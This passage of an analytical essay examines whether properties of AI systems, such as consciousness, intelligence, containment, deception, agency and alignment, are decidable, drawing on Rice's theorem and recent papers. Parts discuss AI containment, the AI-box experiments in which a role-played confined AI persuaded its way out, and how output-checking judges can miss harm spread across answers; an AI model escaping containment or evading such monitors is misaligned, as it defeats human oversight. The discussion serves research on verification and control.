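Hertel also conjectures that, with no time limit, even a conscious detector cannot always be right. The following attempt to prove this is our own. Like Brossard's proof of Rice's theorem, it relies on the fact that no algorithm can solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to tell whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Solutions can be hard to find even when they exist. Mathematicians did not find an integer solution to $x^3 + y^3 + z^3 = 42$ until 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits.

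For any such equation, we can write a program S that does the following:

1. It tries every combination of integers in turn.
2. If a combination solves the equation, it runs the conscious routine.

If the search itself is never conscious, S becomes conscious exactly when the equation has a solution. A detector that was always right would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem. No program can do that, so no detector is always right. This holds even if the detector is conscious, because S does not run it.

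The search only adds, multiplies and compares numbers. It never runs an arbitrary program M, which is what caused the problem in the proof from the halting problem. We need only one polynomial equation with a parameter a, chosen so that no algorithm can decide which values of a give a solution. We therefore need to assume only that one short loop is unconscious for every value of a. Hertel's second assumption, that the algorithms typical of undecidability proofs are not conscious, seems to allow this.

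If all searches of this kind are unconscious, then every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent, which also answers Hertel's open question. For any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program returns y on input x. Another program can compute the same function by taking x, searching for a y that makes the equation solvable, and returning it. Hertel says that consciousness would then give our species no evolutionary advantage, "at least in an absolute computational sense". It could still give a great advantage in speed, because the search would usually take extremely long.

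A defender of closure under simulation might reject the assumption that the search is unconscious. If a program simulates a brain, any solution to the standard equation for that program encodes a complete record of its run. To check a solution, the search has to confirm that every step of the simulated brain follows from the one before. If this counts as simulating the brain, the search is conscious. Even if the brain program never halts and the equation has no solution, some of the failed combinations may encode the program's first million steps. Using another undecidable problem would probably not avoid this objection, since the usual undecidability proofs also encode arbitrary computations.

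Going through numbers that encode a brain's activity cannot be enough for consciousness, because a trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on also reaches every such number. The defender has to say that checking the numbers makes the difference. But the search finds its next combination by counting, not by applying the brain's rules to its current state. Chalmers's account requires a system to move to the right next state from any given state, so on that account the search does not seem to run the brain program. A looser account of simulation might include the search, but it would risk bringing back Putnam's conclusion that rocks run programs too.

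The defender could also use Hertel's stated reason and say that the search is conscious whenever the original program is, because both compute the same function. But consciousness would then be extensional, and therefore still undecidable by Rice's theorem.

If some algorithm can recognise consciousness in a finite run, consciousness is at least semi-decidable, because we can run the program and wait. If the search is unconscious, the absence of consciousness is not semi-decidable, because confirming that S is never conscious would confirm that its equation has no solution. Hertel wants a detector partly so that companies could prove that their products are not sentient. No method could prove this for every unconscious program, but a company might still find a proof for its own product.

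### Evidence about particular systems

Formal Philosophy points out that Rice's theorem allows detectors that work only for a limited class of programs, and scores that provide evidence without settling the question. The other results here allow both too.

Many researchers now look for indicators, features that theories of consciousness treat as important. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), Butlin and colleagues derived fourteen indicators in 2023 from theories such as global workspace theory, taking computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. Most of these indicators concern a system's internal processes, so researchers have to examine how it works as well as what it outputs.

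*From cacophony to hierarchy* develops a method that does not assume functionalism. It distinguishes five levels at which the features that matter for consciousness might lie: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the organisation of a living body, and the relation between an organism and its environment. Each level has its own indicators, which a statistical model uses to estimate how likely the system is to be conscious if that level is the one that matters. The model then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the levels that we think are more likely to matter.

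Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on computation, and a 2% chance if it depends on the organisation of a living body. Someone who gives these two views equal weight would put the overall chance at 31%, while someone who gives the first view a weight of one tenth would put it at 7.8%.

The model gives 1.00 for a human and 0.00 for a thermostat. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how someone reads the evidence and weights the levels. This range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measurement. Undecidability explains little of it, because people would still disagree about which level matters even if an algorithm could decide whether a system has each indicator.

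Palminteri and Wu, in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, would attribute consciousness to a machine when this helps to explain and predict its behaviour, as we do with other people. They do not expect any single test to be conclusive. In their Bayesian account, we start with a prior probability that the system is conscious and revise it as we observe what the system does.

How much a behaviour should change our estimate of the probability that a system is conscious depends on how much more likely the behaviour is if the system is conscious than if it is not. If it is ten times as likely, a prior probability of 1% rises to about 9%. If it is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 1%. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that this is a particular problem for language models. They are trained to imitate human conversation, so they may describe feelings whether or not they have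 any.

*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (McClelland, 2024) raises a more basic objection to using indicators for AI, which is that the evidence for theories of consciousness comes from living organisms. If a global workspace accompanies consciousness in humans and other animals, the workspace may be enough by itself, or it may produce consciousness only in an organism. We cannot learn which is true by finding a workspace in a computer. McClelland therefore thinks we should remain agnostic even about a future AI that has all fourteen of Butlin and colleagues' indicators. This objection does not depend on computability, and would apply even to a system small enough to examine completely.

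One reply is that the weights already reflect this uncertainty, but the weights themselves need a basis. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 views of consciousness, using weights from a pilot survey for which they approached about 30 experts. They found that the evidence was against language models from 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it was much weaker than the evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, being conscious. McClelland would probably not accept these weights, because he wants verdicts on AI consciousness to rest only on scientific evidence, and a survey of experts records their opinions.

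## Goals, intelligence and other agent properties

Several properties of agents have exact definitions, so it is easier to say what they depend on than what consciousness depends on. An agent is, roughly, a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each possible action, after every interaction history. Observationally equivalent systems have the same policy, so any property that depends only on the policy is extensional.

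### Intelligence and efficiency

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as average success over all computable environments. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The intelligence of π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

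This score depends only on the policy, so a program that takes a thousand years over each action scores the same as a fast one with the same policy. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its score is above a given threshold, unless every program scores above it or none does. We can compute a more limited score for any program that always answers by running it for 1,000 actions in each of a finite list of simulated environments and taking the average.

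Fox thinks that intelligence also depends on how efficiently a program runs. He argues that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question. He conjectures that there is some computable time limit that every intelligent machine runs within. Since we can slow down any program without changing the function it computes, intelligence would then be non-extensional, and Rice's theorem would not apply. He makes the same conjecture about morality, with the example of a self-driving bus that has less than a second to choose between a cliff and a collision.

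Intelligence could still be undecidable. Suppose Y is an intelligent program. For any machine M and input w, we can write a new program that, on an input of length n, first runs M on w for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the new program answers as Y would. Otherwise it returns a blank. If M never halts on w, the new program gives all of Y's answers after a short delay. If M halts after k steps, the new program returns a blank for every input of length k or more. An algorithm that recognised intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, provided that the program is still intelligent with the delay and is not intelligent if it returns those blanks.

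The condition about blanks is doubtful, because k may be enormous. A program that talks sensibly until the conversation is longer than all the books ever written still seems intelligent. If only inputs up to a fixed length matter and the time limit is also fixed, we could in principle run the program on all of them.

Fox also proves that a set of programs is undecidable if it contains all the programs for at least one function, plus a finite but non-zero number of others. He suggests that this result might apply to intelligence or morality. But it cannot if his conjectures are right, because every function has some programs that are too slow to count as intelligent or moral, so neither the set of intelligent programs nor the set of moral ones contains all the programs for any function.

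Fox disagrees with Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) partly because they define containment differently. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they judge containment by a machine's outputs, which makes it extensional. Fox counts it as non-extensional because a machine could write a secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, and then erase it.

Containment is also undecidable on Fox's definition. Suppose the secret contains two 1s in a row. Given a machine M and an input w, we can build a program that runs M on w through an interpreter that puts a 0 after every symbol it writes, then writes the secret if M halts. The added 0s prevent the simulation itself from writing the secret, so the program is contained exactly when M never halts, which is undecidable. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, but his evidence is a set of experiments in which Eliezer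 Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked his way out three times in five. These experiments are evidence about how easily people can be persuaded, not about what an algorithm can decide.

### Deception

Whether a system is deceptive depends on what it represents as true as well as on what it reports. Suppose two programs look at photographs of a safe and report whether it is empty. Program A records the right answer and reports the opposite. Program B has a faulty image recogniser, so it records the wrong answer and reports what it recorded. Both programs give the same report on every photograph, but only A's reports contradict its own records.

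We can tell the programs apart by reading their code only if we know what their records mean. Suppose A stores a 1 when the safe is empty. If we interpret 1 as "full", A is an honest program with a faulty recogniser, just like B. The rest of the system may show what the 1 means. If the same record controls a robot arm that opens only full safes, and the arm leaves a safe shut when the record is 1, then 1 probably means "empty". But if B's record controlled an arm in the same way, that arm would open different safes, and we could tell the programs apart by their behaviour.

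### Why behaviour does not determine goals

A similar problem arises when we try to work out what someone wants from what they do. Suppose Anna always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Anna chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the values are |

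Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an agent's goals cannot be inferred from its policy alone. For any policy, we can define a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. An agent that maximises this reward follows the policy, as does one that minimises the negative of this reward and one that ignores rewards and has the policy built in. More observations cannot distinguish these agents, because all three always act the same way.

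The simplest explanation of a person's policy may not be the right one. Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The three explanations above need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation may be longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about how people plan or what they value.

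If systems with the same policy can have different goals, then having a particular goal is not extensional. A program's text may contain a list of values, but we still need to know whether the program treats high values as good or bad.

### Agents and devices

One can also ask whether a system has goals at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. A device description states how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description states a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for reaching it.

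The examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A network that plays go well is easier to predict as an agent, even if it reacts to each position without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its connection strengths. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat the room when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature".

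To make this exact, let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions according to a weighted average of device descriptions, and $M_g$ the same for agent descriptions. If we start by thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{history}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled it as a device that responds only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which allows $4^{24}$ different rules. They also modelled it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

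| Behaviour | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Whether an observer judges the object to be an agent or a device also depends on whether they assume that agents can change their goals. In another test, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device if the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if the observer assumes that they occasionally do.

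The main version of the calculation averages over every mistake rate from 0 to 100%, which brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose a balloon is above and to the right of the object, with no walls nearby, so that two of the four possible moves bring the object closer and two take it further away. If the object is treated as an agent seeking that balloon, always moving away gets exactly the same probability as always moving closer. An object that always moves away may well be an agent, but the calculation gives it the wrong goal.

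The choice of device descriptions also matters. If they include every computable rule, some of them are programs that plan towards goals, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, c. The odds in favour of an agent can then never rise much above $2^c$ to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run, which greatly weakens this effect.

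For a given observer and environment, two systems with the same interaction history are classified the same way, whatever is inside them, so Block's lookup table would count as an agent if it behaved like one.

### Agents that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

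Suppose two robots always turn left at a junction, towards a charger. Engineers trained one by rewarding it for reaching the charger, so it would have learned to turn right if the charger had been on the right. The other turns left because its designer tossed a coin, so it would have turned left wherever the charger was. The robots could have identical program text and respond identically to every future input. Yet if the definition of an agent takes their training into account, only the trained robot is an agent. Agency would then depend on a system's origin, just as the content of Swampman's thoughts depends on his origin in historical theories.

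*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition but also requires the system to be aware that its actions have different effects. If neither robot can learn any more, neither is an agent in this sense. A robot that noticed that turning left now led away from the charger, and started turning right, would be an agent. This version of the property is extensional, because a policy already specifies what the robot does in histories where this change happens.

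The two versions need different tests. If the robot's origin matters, we have to repeat the training with the charger somewhere else. If only the finished robot matters, we can move the charger and watch what the robot does.

### Choosing a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that we cannot say whether something is an agent until we have chosen a frame of reference. They start by defining an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal.

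Each part of the definition involves a choice. For a thermostat, we must decide whether the boundary includes the heater, and whether the thermostat or the person who set it is the source of its actions. We also need a reason to count "keep the room at 20 degrees" as its goal but not "obey the laws of physics", and a standard for how much its behaviour must vary to count as adapting. Abel and colleagues expect other definitions of agency to require a frame too.

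Agency depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on a frame, and it is a matter of fact once we choose the road as the frame. We have to choose the frame before asking whether agency is decidable, because the frame determines which property an algorithm is supposed to decide.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that undecidability separates autonomous systems from all others. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, uses these states to generate its actions, and can sense and change its environment. Azadi claims that for every such system, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable.

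The proof uses an agent whose internal states match those of a universal Turing machine and whose environment serves as the tape, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting state of the agent and environment, whether the agent will ever reach its halting state.

This proves that some autonomous systems raise undecidable questions, but not that all of them do. A thermostat that counts the minutes and never turns the heater off within five minutes of turning it on seems to meet all three conditions. Yet if the room has finitely many states, and each state determines the next, we can find out which states the thermostat will reach by following it until it repeats itself. Azadi's proof also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, including imitating any Turing machine, and the undecidability comes mostly from this assumption.

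Undecidable questions arise for ordinary programming-language interpreters as well as for autonomous systems. The agent in the proof is itself an algorithm, although Azadi says that AI systems cannot have genuine agency because they are algorithmic.

Azadi further argues that undecidability makes some of a system's behaviour "computationally irreducible", which means that no method can predict it much faster than a full simulation. This does not follow. A machine could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and only count at all other times. We could then find its state at time one billion by working out only 30 steps. Whether it will ever halt is still undecidable, because we can calculate each future state quickly but have no general way to know how many states to check. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also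 claims that sufficiently expressive AI systems must be undecidable and irreducible, and infers that powerful models will be unpredictable.

### Is alignment undecidable?

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend or in line with their values. Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of partial functions, which makes it extensional. Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is aligned.

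He also considers systems that rewrite themselves using a fixed rule, which turns each program into a new version and treats programs that compute the same function alike. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the new version has the same safety status as the old one. He concludes that, even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be, and that safety certificates can last only for systems whose function has stopped changing.

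The theorem is correct, but neither conclusion follows. Call a program safe if it answers every input with an even number. Let the rule add 1 to all of a program's answers if its answer to input 0 is 0, and add 2 otherwise. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. But if we know that a program is safe, we can find out whether its next version will be safe by running the current version once, on input 0. A program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8. Its function never stops changing, yet we can easily prove that every version is safe.

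In this example, the undecidable part is whether an arbitrary program is safe to begin with. Under some other rules, the next version's safety is undecidable even for programs that we know are safe now. For example, a rule could treat half of a program's answer to input 0 as the number of a Turing machine, and make the new version give odd answers if that machine halts.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a verifier can inspect only finitely much of a program's behaviour, so the uninspected part could always contain a fault. This is true of black-box testing, but a proof from the program's text can cover every input. He adds that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, and so equally hard to verify. But if a capable system supplies a proof that it is safe, a simple program can check the proof.

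*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a result by Ayushi Agarwal that deciding whether a system has an alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Großmann accepts that many restricted systems may be easy to verify, but thinks we should consider the worst case if we want general guarantees.

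Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but it doesn't rule out a guarantee that one particular system will behave well in every situation. Such a guarantee has to cover only that system's worst case.

Großmann's other arguments do not depend on computability. People disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and their values change. Even a system that fails only once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Individually aligned systems may still cause harm when they interact with one another and with human institutions.

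| Claim | Extensional property? | Unlimited time or memory? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment is undecidable (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | All programs |
| Autonomy implies undecidability (Azadi) | No, because it concerns internal states | Yes, in the environment | One agent, all starting states |
| Alignment is undecidable (Gumbau Mezquita) | Yes | Yes | All programs |
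| Persistence of safety is undecidable (Gumbau Mezquita) | Yes | Yes | All programs, one rule for changing them |
| Alignment is hard to verify (Großmann) | Yes, if it concerns only outputs | Only for the undecidable cases | All systems of a given kind |

### Designing systems that we can verify

Engineers can choose which systems to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if two components always output numbers between 0 and 1, so does a system that averages their outputs. Sometimes one extra component is enough. If an image classifier should output a probability, a final step can replace negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, whatever the rest of the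 network does.

They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. Suppose a program called the judge can decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If a system takes inputs of L bits and always halts, we can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and use the judge to check each output. This makes alignment decidable, though the system may turn out to be misaligned.

The limit on input length matters as much as the guarantee of halting, because some questions about always-halting programs are undecidable if inputs can have any length. Melo and colleagues accept that checking every input is intractable even with a limit. A 38-character message takes about 300 bits, so there are about 2 × $10^{90}$ possible inputs of that length.

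Gumbau Mezquita objects that this approach works for one finite system at a time, while a system that modifies itself might turn into any of infinitely many others. This is a problem only if the system can grow without limit. If it and all its later versions must fit in a fixed amount of memory, there are only finitely many versions to check.

A language model that stops after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly might not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps, or a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter guarantees that the agent halts, but the utility function does so only if the agent maximises it. Relying on the utility function therefore assumes an answer to the question Melo and colleagues set out to resolve, which is whether a system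 pursues the objective its designers specified.

Their most practical suggestion is to have the judge check each output as the system produces it, instead of checking every input in advance, and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default. Like the filter that stops a robot from doing X, this works without predicting what the system will do. But someone has to write the judge, and a judge that checks only one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Großmann cites research in which answers that were safe individually revealed harmful information when combined. To catch this, the judge would need access to the whole interaction history, and perhaps to the answers other systems had given the same person.
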